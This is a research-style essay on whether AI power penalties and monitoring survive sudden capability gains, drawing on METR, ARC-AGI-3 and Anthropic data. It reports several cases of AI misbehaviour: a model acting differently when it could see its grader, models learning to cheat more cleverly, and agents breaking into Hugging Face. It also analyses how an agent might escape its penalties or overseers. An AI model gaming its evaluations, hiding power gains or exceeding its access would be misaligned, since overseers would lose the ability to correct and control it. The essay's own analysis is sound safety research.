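One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that gradual progress is a reason for optimism, because if each new model were only 10% more capable than the last, alignment methods that worked on one would probably work on the next. The commenter cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed to train a model rises with the 20th power of its accuracy, so doubling the accuracy would take about a million times as much.

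Byrnes replied that this covers only improvements developers make from outside. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. An agent that learned in the same way could gain power between one model and the next, when no test was scheduled.

### Whether alignment might generalize further than capabilities

Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, think alignment may carry over to new situations more easily than capabilities do. Byrnes illustrates their reasoning with a super-plague. He has no idea how to make one, but he firmly opposes anyone doing so. People can judge outcomes they couldn't bring about, so an AI that has learned their preferences should know which outcomes they want, even ones far beyond its own abilities.

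This reasoning helps a power penalty less than it helps a plain instruction. The instruction "stay out of the server room" covers ways of getting in that nobody has thought of yet. The penalty must measure how much each action adds to the robot's power, which nobody can do for a method they don't know about.

Byrnes remains mostly pessimistic about the plain instruction too. He doubts that an AI's wish to be obedient would last through repeated rounds of new ideas and options. People who use today's models stay involved at nearly every step, so they can say what they want whenever something new comes up. They would lose that chance with an agent that worked and learned alone.

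### If the transition came in a weak system

The danger of a sharp left turn depends on how capable the AI is when it happens. If the first one came in a system well below human ability, developers would see alignment fail in an AI that couldn't do much harm. The warehouse engineers, for example, might discover that their penalty had stopped working when a clumsy robot took a box of pens. Developers could then repeat the experiment, find out which methods had failed, and try others.

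If alignment held until AI systems were far better researchers than people, developers could use those systems to work on the problem first. The worst time for alignment to fail would be somewhere near human level, when a system could do serious damage but developers had neither earlier failures to learn from nor superhuman AI to help them.

The order in which abilities arrive also matters. An AI might be able to do great harm with published knowledge and good organisation before it could make scientific discoveries. If its alignment failed at that stage, its lack of scientific talent would do little to prevent that harm. The important question for a power penalty is therefore whether it stops working before or after the agent becomes able to do something irreversible.

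Researchers can put a weak system in conditions that encourage failure instead of waiting for it to go wrong. Soares would probably learn less from this than others would, because by a sharp left turn he means the arrival of intelligence general enough to be dangerous. A failure in a weak system wouldn't be an example of that, and he doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn happens.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

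By early 2026, some researchers no longer believed that developers would have to get alignment right on the first try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, since progress has been very smooth and no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be time for such gradual improvement.

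Smooth progress helps only if developers learn the right thing from each failure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), argues that repeated testing can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that just patching each new symptom creates problems for later. Engineers would be patching symptoms if they penalized the robot for taking cards, then for picking locks with wire, then for following workers through open doors.

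New experiments bear on whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including some in fields outside the training, and the gains lasted despite attempts to undermine them. This counts against the idea that alignment training is always shallow. However, this is a company's report on its own models, and none of them had a sudden, broad gain in ability during the study.

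Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes two experiments that seem to support opposite conclusions. In 2025, Owain Evans and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, recommending theft and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, found this hopeful because good behaviour might spread just as widely from a few examples.

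In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated on tests, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only when they told it that it would be graded and let it see the grader.

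For a power penalty, Hacker Opus is the more worrying of the two because it behaved differently when it thought someone was grading it. An agent that learned to avoid power only where it expected a penalty would pass the engineers' tests and might stop avoiding it elsewhere, even without a leap in ability.

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, says in his 2026 lectures that penalizing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. An agent under a power penalty could similarly learn to gain power in ways the penalty doesn't measure. Christiano expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can.

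Alex Turner, who helped design the AUP penalty, is more hopeful. Shapira says in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner still shares many of the concerns about AI catastrophe but thinks technical alignment work is going better than expected.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared 14 models and found that alignment doesn't simply follow from ability. On a shopping task that all of them could do about equally well, their alignment scores varied almost threefold. On two harder tasks, 39% of the variation in alignment was unrelated to capability, although the statistical evidence was borderline for one of them. But comparing different models can't show how one model's alignment changes as its abilities grow.

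### What would count as evidence

Soares says a few things could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence that contradicted his picture, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance what those thresholds are. He considers a model's skill at answering moral questions little evidence either way, and admits that, inconveniently, sceptics may have no reason to change their minds until it is too late. His position therefore implies that good behaviour by today's models can't refute his argument, and that their failures support it only if they come with a broad gain in ability.

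More specific observations would help with each of the three claims.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize widely and suddenly | Scores in several unrelated fields leap between two tests, with no new training in those fields | Each new field needs its own data, and scores rise over many tests |
| Alignment methods fail | An agent that avoided power stops doing so after a general gain in ability, and retraining fixes only the cases it includes | The agent goes on avoiding power after several such gains, even by routes it never met in training and when it doesn't expect a test |
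| Humans can't intervene in time | Developers discover a large gain only after the agent has used it | Developers repeatedly notice such gains and correct for them before any harm |

The case for a sudden leap across many fields depends mainly on an analogy with humans, the only example of such a leap, and Pope's account of culture gives a good reason to doubt that AI training would repeat it. Byrnes's version depends less on the analogy, since it requires only that an AI learn to do what groups of scientists already do, but it also gives less reason to expect the change to be quick.

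The claim that alignment will fail rests partly on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use condoms. It also rests on a separate argument that many different goals can fit the same training. Small experiments support this second argument, but they don't show that greater ability would push an agent towards the wrong goal. For that, Soares relies on the reasoning that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

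A real case, not just an analogy, supports the fear that people will be too slow. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn what one of its agents had done on an Australian government website.

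## How fast frontier models have gained ability

Sudden gains in AI power should show up to some degree in the scores of successive frontier models. Most long-running records show fast but fairly steady growth. But on one recent test, the best score rose from almost zero to more than 50% in under six months.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rates a model by the length of the software tasks it can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

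METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent usually works several times faster.

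GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Engineers who knew only the horizon couldn't tell which group a particular dangerous task belonged to.

### Competing doubling times

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are around four months. The UK's AISI, for example, estimated 4.2 months from METR's data, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

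The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is from November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

These figures differ partly because they cover different periods. A trend that starts in 2019 includes several slower years, while one that starts in 2024 depends on fewer models, so a single strong release can change it a lot.

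The table shows the earlier timing model's results for the figures, assuming that tests run every three months and the correction takes one month. The horizon stands in for the agent's power.

| Doubling time | Largest ratio of real to measured power | Window if designers tolerate a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 7 months |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 4 months |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 3.6 months |
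| 89 days | 2.6 | 2.9 months |

Quarterly tests would leave plenty of room if the long-run trend still held. They leave none if ability doubles every four months, and if it doubles every 89 days, the penalty would be outside the designers' tolerance for about the last month of every cycle. Monthly tests would bring the ratio down to 1.6 even at the 89-day rate.

### Why task length is only a stand-in for power

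Doubling an agent's horizon can raise its chance of completing a task by a little or a lot, depending on the task's length. Suppose the agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work. With a horizon of h hours, its chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is then 2^(−t/h). Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight changes that chance as follows:

| Length of the task | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Increase |
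|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 92% | 1.1 times |
| 8 hours | 25% | 50% | 2 times |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 32 times |

If a person would need an hour to get into the server room, the warehouse robot could already do it and the doubling hardly matters. If a person would need a week, the robot's power to get there has risen 32-fold, although it probably still can't do it in one attempt. GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length show that real agents don't fail this evenly, so the true increases would be less regular.

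METR's tasks are also narrow, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Task-length scores also don't measure what a system has access to, such as whether a robot has a key card.

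### Where the measurement stops working

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs to include enough tasks that the model fails. It had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would take.

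In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) discussed the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The point estimates imply a 2.4-fold increase, while a four-month doubling time predicts about 1.5-fold. But the interval ranged from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold increase, so the test couldn't distinguish a jump from a pause.

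A measure like this fails when it matters most for a power penalty. Suppose the penalty used METR's horizon to measure power, and the reading stuck at 16 hours. If real ability kept doubling every four months, it would be eight times the reading after a year, even without a sudden jump.

The opposite error appears when evaluators add harder tasks. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Someone who compared that with an earlier reading of 16 hours might see a sudden jump, but the older tasks couldn't have measured a full week.

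METR says measuring a model's time horizon usually takes at least one or two weeks, and its chart still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3 after the May 8 update. Those weeks would count toward the time needed to correct a power penalty.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons appears more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If designers can tolerate a ratio of only two, an error that size would exceed their limit before the agent had improved at all. The doubling time could also change if METR gave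 its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

### A general index and a record of hacking ability

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Growth since then has been fairly steady. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. It also gives OpenAI's figure, from the company's own version of the index, as 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

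The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year. Both are close to METR's recent figures, but they don't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

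The index therefore shows that growth sped up in 2024, with no sudden leap. Even so, if the warehouse engineers had based their testing schedule on the trend up to early 2024, later growth between tests would have been nearly twice what they had planned for.

In late 2026, OpenAI suggested tracking a smoother measure, the perplexity of its base models, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it rises and falls with the loss. It would be useful for following general progress but, given the threshold Du and colleagues found, not for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

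Hacking is more directly relevant to a power penalty, because a successful hacker gains access to systems. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, and two models released in 2026 exceeded its trend. Two results are too few to tell whether the trend has steepened or those models jumped ahead of a trend that will continue as before. Either way, a penalty based on the old trend would have been too small for both models.

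### ARC-AGI-3

The hardest case for gradual progress is ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim for itself. People can solve all of the environments. These are the best scores that the foundation reported for frontier models in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
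| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. The last two rows show results for the same model on the same day. For the second result, the harness included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it has available at any moment. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models, so the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% is not evidence that models improved.

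The harness still made a bigger difference than the change of model. It added 37 percentage points, while the best score had risen by about 32 points between July and September. For a power penalty, this counts as a real gain in power if the agent can obtain the better harness, just as the warehouse robot would gain power from a file for its notes. As with internet access, though, engineers can test the harness before they let the agent use it.

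The rise from 0.5% to 30% is harder to explain away. Engineers who measured the best model available in March and bought the best one in July would have relied on a figure one-sixtieth of the correct one.

But ratios between scores exaggerate growth when the starting score is near zero. If we treat the score as a chance of success, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds rose roughly threefold a month in the first period and nearly as fast in the second, so the three points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

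Nobody could have drawn that line in March from a single score of 0.5%, and three data points from two companies are weak evidence of a trend. How large the gain looks also depends heavily on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no good scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra ability, so claims about big leaps and small steps have no firm basis. For a penalty with all-or-nothing goals, the natural scale is the chance of success. On that scale the gain was 30 percentage points in about four months, and any estimate from March was useless by July.

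### Jumps in older technologies

Past inventions give a rough idea of how often progress jumps. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for jumps in 38 trends, such as building height, ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Its report *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) lists ten events that each clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate all at once. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which greatly increased the power of explosives relative to their weight.

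On average, a trend had about one such leap per thousand years. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends in which they suspected a leap.

This makes an enormous jump in AI look unlikely in any one year, but it is little help in judging the smaller jumps that would matter to a penalty. The fivefold overnight jump in the timing model equals 2.3 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that is about nine months of progress, far below AI Impacts' threshold of a century. A technology that moves this fast can outrun a quarterly test without a jump large enough to meet that threshold.

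### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Steady growth could become much faster if AI systems did a growing share of AI research, since each generation would help build the next one sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a confidential version of the document was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

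METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain.

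If the rule of five points per doubling held, a pace twice as fast would cut a four-month doubling time to two months. In the timing model, the largest ratio under quarterly tests would then rise from two to four. To keep the ratio from exceeding two, designers would have to test every month, because the correction would take one of the two months available.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was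 partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs.

The most striking numbers are the least reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive with AI as without it. METR gave this little weight because the answers came from informal polls and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for similar reasons, including its small sample and how hard it is for people to judge such things accurately.

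The acceleration can look like a single step or a lasting change in speed, depending on which models are included. thezvi concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, so an outsider's estimate based only on public models would be out of date by the time it was published. A company that tested its own models every quarter could also miss one.

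The loop still depends on people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. It also reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Specialists at OpenAI said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's 16.4 index points a year are 17% more than Epoch's 14, far short of a doubling. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and isn't confident in that conclusion.

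### What agents manage at work

Tests with clear answers may overstate what AI can do in a real job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These increases correspond to doubling times of seven months for the shorter tasks and just under five months for the longer ones. With quarterly tests, the timing model gives largest ratios of about 1.5 and 1.8 for these doubling times. This growth is slower than METR's recent trend but still fast enough to matter.

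OpenAI cautions that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If the tasks became harder, the true improvement was larger than measured. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so a penalty based on the overall rate would be wrong for both.

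Naam considers data like these much better evidence than test scores. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Task lengths forecast from the Epoch index and METR's horizons would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

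Workplace results are also biased, however, because employees give vague instructions and some of the tasks may be impossible. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for this reason. An agent's failure to guess what a colleague wanted is weak evidence of what it could do in pursuit of a goal it had already worked out. Its real power, in the sense that matters for a penalty, could therefore be well above the workplace figures, even if it is below the test scores.

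Even a developer with all the internal data can find it hard to tell how capable its models are. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after July 15. If the power of Anthropic's best model doubled every four months, it would have nearly doubled by then.

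## Penalty designs meant to hold through a jump

If engineers can't update a power penalty before a jump, they could try to design one that works even when it is out of date. They might start with a very heavy penalty and lower it slowly, add a safety margin, or use a high estimate of the agent's power. They might also freeze the agent's policy until they have re-estimated its power, or have a separate model estimate it.

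A design might have to cope with steady growth, a jump of known maximum size or a jump of unknown size. For the warehouse robot, steady growth brings real power to about 1.6 times measured power just before each update. The known maximum is a fivefold jump. The arithmetic below assumes that an outdated penalty is too small by the same factor as the power estimate, although the penalty can be off by much more.

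### Starting with a heavy penalty

If the penalty weight λ is high enough, the agent does nothing, because the penalty for every useful action exceeds its reward. Designers can start there and lower λ in small steps until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this because, on their crate level, side effects appeared only at low values of λ.

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out when this is safe. In his model, the agent picks the plan with the highest reward minus λ times the plan's impact. As λ falls, the agent moves to plans with more reward and more impact. It prefers a bigger plan B to plan A when

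λ < (reward of B − reward of A) / (impact of B − impact of A)

Turner's condition is that catastrophic plans incur a much larger penalty than the most impactful plan the designers would accept, for example ten times as large. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best acceptable plan earns at least 0.3 more than the worst. Once λ is low enough to guarantee an acceptable plan, it can fall by another factor of three before a catastrophic plan could become the agent's best choice. Designers who halve λ at each step will stop in time, but dividing it by ten might take the agent straight from idle to catastrophic.

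Whether a starting λ of 1 is cautious depends on the units used to measure impact. Turner suggests beginning with an allowance about as large as the impact of making one paperclip.

But the proof covers a fixed list of plans, and a jump changes the list. In this made-up example, the engineers have lowered λ to 0.09, and the robot has just started doing its job. Taking over the server room requires 32 steps, each with an impact of 1, until the robot learns that a key card shortens the route to 8 steps.

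| Plan | Reward | Impact | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the ordinary job | 0.3 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Take over the server room, before the jump | 1 | 32 | −1.88 |
| Take over the server room, after the jump | 1 | 8 | 0.28 |

Before the jump, the takeover has more than ten times the impact of the ordinary job, which satisfies Turner's condition. Afterwards it has less than three times the impact, and the robot prefers the takeover. Every number in the table is correct, so re-estimating the robot's power wouldn't help. The engineers would have to find out about the jump and then raise λ again.

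An outdated estimate can also break the condition. If catastrophic plans really have ten times the impact of acceptable ones, Turner's guarantee holds as long as the estimate is too low by no more than a factor of three. That margin covers steady growth but not a fivefold jump. A fivefold jump would require an impact ratio of about 17, and no ratio is large enough for every possible jump.

Developers may also deliberately lower λ too far. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Turner expected competition to push companies to allow their AIs a little more impact, and many companies to decide independently how far to go. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of going too far, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

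### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A program could also adjust λ while the agent works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this rule after every action:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the share of harmful actions the designers will tolerate, and η is the step size. The penalty gets heavier after harm and slowly lighter after safe actions. Overman and Bayati prove that the share of harmful actions ends up no higher than α, even if conditions change in the worst possible way. The proof requires a safe default action that the agent falls back on when λ is high enough.

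They tested the rule in a gridworld where the amount of wildlife the agent could harm rose and fell with the seasons. An agent with a fixed λ and one with a self-adjusting λ caused harm on about the same share of steps (22.5% and 22.9%), but the self-adjusting agent earned more reward (70 compared with 62). In another test, the chance that the agent's preferred option was harmful jumped from 20% to 80%, and the rule kept actual harm within about two percentage points of its target. But the agent's abilities stayed the same in both tests.

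After a jump in ability, the rule wouldn't respond until the agent had done harm. Suppose the penalty λ needed for safety rises from 1 to 5. With an α of 0.05 and an η of 0.1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.095, so the agent could do harm 43 times in a row before the penalty stopped it. Overman and Bayati prove that such runs are possible, and they acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Scratching 43 crates would be tolerable in the warehouse, but disabling the off-switch even once would not. Safe actions also weaken the penalty, and in this example 800 in a row would bring λ back down from 5 to 1.

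Late reports of harm make the guarantee much weaker. If reports can arrive D actions late, the limit on the average rate of harm rises by D divided by the number of actions so far. If the robot takes 1,000 actions a day and reports take 30 days, D is 30,000, and the delay would still add one percentage point to the limit after 3 million actions, or about eight years.

### The cost of a safety margin

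Multiplying the penalty by a margin has the same effect as multiplying λ. A fivefold margin is enough if the penalty is never more than five times too small.

There is little opportunity for this in the published gridworlds, because finishing the task ends all the agent's abilities and earns a net reward of only 1 − λ.

| Margin | λ after the margin | Net reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.33 |
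| 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.005 | −0.005 |
| 1.6 | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 3.35 | −2.35 |

Even the margin for steady growth, 1.6, would make this agent useless. Designers could start from a lower λ, but a fivefold margin would require a λ below 0.2, which might be too low to prevent side effects even when the estimates were right.

A real robot doesn't lose all its abilities when it delivers a crate, so it could probably work under a larger margin. Designers could also apply the margin only to gains in ability, which would leave the penalty for finishing the task unchanged. But charging its battery or fetching a trolley would count as a gain too, and a fivefold penalty might discourage the robot from doing either.

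A modest margin is sometimes enough. In one of the earlier key-card examples, the outdated penalty was 0.335 when it should have been 5.36, and taking the card earned a task reward of 1. Multiplying the outdated penalty by a margin of three would have raised it to 1.005, just enough to make the robot leave the card.

When the outdated penalty is zero, as it was in January, multiplying it by five or any other margin still gives zero. A fixed penalty on every action would avoid this problem, but it would add up over a long task. The gridworld agent nets 0.33 for finishing, so a penalty of 0.1 per move would make any task longer than three moves not worth doing.

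### High estimates of power

Engineers who are unsure how capable the robot is could base the penalty on a high estimate of its power instead of the average. Suppose they have ten models that estimate its chance of reaching the upper floor. With the card, nine models give 0.15 and one gives 0.9. Without the card, all ten give 0.1. The average with the card is 0.225, so the penalty for taking it is 0.67 × (0.225 − 0.1) / 0.1, or about 0.84. If taking the card earns a task reward of 1, the robot takes it. Under the highest estimate, the penalty is 5.36, and the robot leaves the card.

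To be cautious about gains, engineers should compare the AI's highest plausible ability after acting with its lowest plausible ability after doing nothing. Using a high estimate for both would shrink the difference.

Using the highest estimate works only if at least one estimate allows for the new skill. If all ten models were trained on January's data and gave estimates of 0.15, the highest would be no better than the average. Engineers who knew the maximum size of a jump could enter it themselves, perhaps after seeing a precursor. If they knew nothing about its size, they would have to assume that any action might make success certain. Picking up an ordinary crate would then incur a penalty of 0.67 × 0.9 / 0.1, or about 6, and the robot would stop working.

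*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, but it calculates the penalty from values averaged over the possible states. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a card opens the server room, the penalty counts only a tenth of what the robot would gain from access.

Nayebi also proves a limit on how often such an agent fails in a single decision:

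chance of failure ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones, ε_model is the largest error in its estimated utility, and C depends on how the designers weight its goals. With a made-up C of 5 and perfect choices, an ε_model of 0.01 keeps the chance of failure below 20%. If a jump raised the error to 0.05, the limit would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

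Nayebi's design has another safeguard besides the penalty. The agent's highest priority is to wait for a human's decision before it acts, and it could still follow that rule even if its power estimate were badly wrong.

### Freezing the policy

Engineers could also keep the robot from using new skills until they had measured them. The robot would work with a fixed policy while a copy learned in a simulator. Every three months, the engineers would measure the copy's power, spend a month updating the penalty, and only then give the robot the new policy.

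This design can handle a jump of any size if the tests find the new skill, but the working robot always lags behind the copy. If ability doubles every six months, the robot would have only 63% of the copy's ability just before each update. After a fivefold jump, it would have a fifth or less until the next update.

The published AUP results are already for frozen agents, because Turner and colleagues scored a fixed policy at the end of training. During training, though, those agents could push crates into corners and bump into humans, so a real robot would need to be trained in a simulator.

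Engineers would also have to control the robot's notes and tools, which can make it more powerful without changing its policy. They would have to keep the copy from reaching anything outside the simulator, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### A separate model as the estimator

A separate model may predict what an action makes possible before the agent can. If it predicts that a key card will open doors, it can penalize the robot for picking one up in January, before the robot learns what the card does. The penalty then isn't out of date when the robot learns this in February.

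Overman and Bayati replace AUP's Q-values with scores from several overseer models. Their penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the safe default. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure while five overseers, all running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, judged its options on things like harm and honesty. The violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, close to the 10% target, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. This is encouraging evidence that weaker models can restrain a stronger one, but the overseers judged ethics, not power, and the gap in ability between the models stayed the same.

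A jump could leave the penalty weight, λ, too low to guarantee safety. Overman and Bayati show that a λ of B/κ is enough, where B is the most the agent can gain over the default action and κ is the smallest penalty that any harmful action incurs at a weight of 1. If B is 1 and κ is 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough. If the agent learns to make harmful actions look almost harmless, κ might fall to 0.05, and the λ that guarantees safety would rise to 20. If the overseers saw no difference between harmful and harmless actions, no λ would work.

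If the agent's capabilities grew steadily, developers could upgrade the overseers along with it. If they expected a jump of known size, they would need overseers that already understood what the agent could do after the jump. If the jump could be any size, they couldn't be sure that any overseer was good enough.

### Turner's revised penalty

In 2020, Turner proposed a new formula for very capable agents, partly because the original penalty shrinks as an agent becomes more powerful:

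Penalty = λ · max(V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, ∅))

V is the most reward the agent could expect to earn for its own task from a given situation onwards, and Q(now, ∅) is what it could expect if it did nothing for one step. Turner left out auxiliary goals because he reasoned that agents seek power to achieve their own goals, so an agent can't hide a gain by keeping its ability at some other goal constant. He also left out immediate reward and losses of ability, so that the agent could earn reward freely as long as its power didn't grow.

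The denominator is the disadvantage of inaction, or how much the agent loses by doing nothing for a step. In the earlier example, the robot had learned to pick locks, so the key card raised its chance of getting upstairs only from 0.85 to 0.9, and the original penalty was about 0.04. Now suppose getting upstairs is the robot's task and taking the card is its best action. If we ignore discounting, the numerator and denominator are both 0.05, so the penalty is the full λ of 0.67.

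The revised penalty may also go out of date less easily. The robot has a reason to take the card only if its estimates for its own task show that the card is useful, and the penalty uses those same estimates, not separate auxiliary tables that could lag behind them. This doesn't help a trained policy, which doesn't calculate the penalty as it acts.

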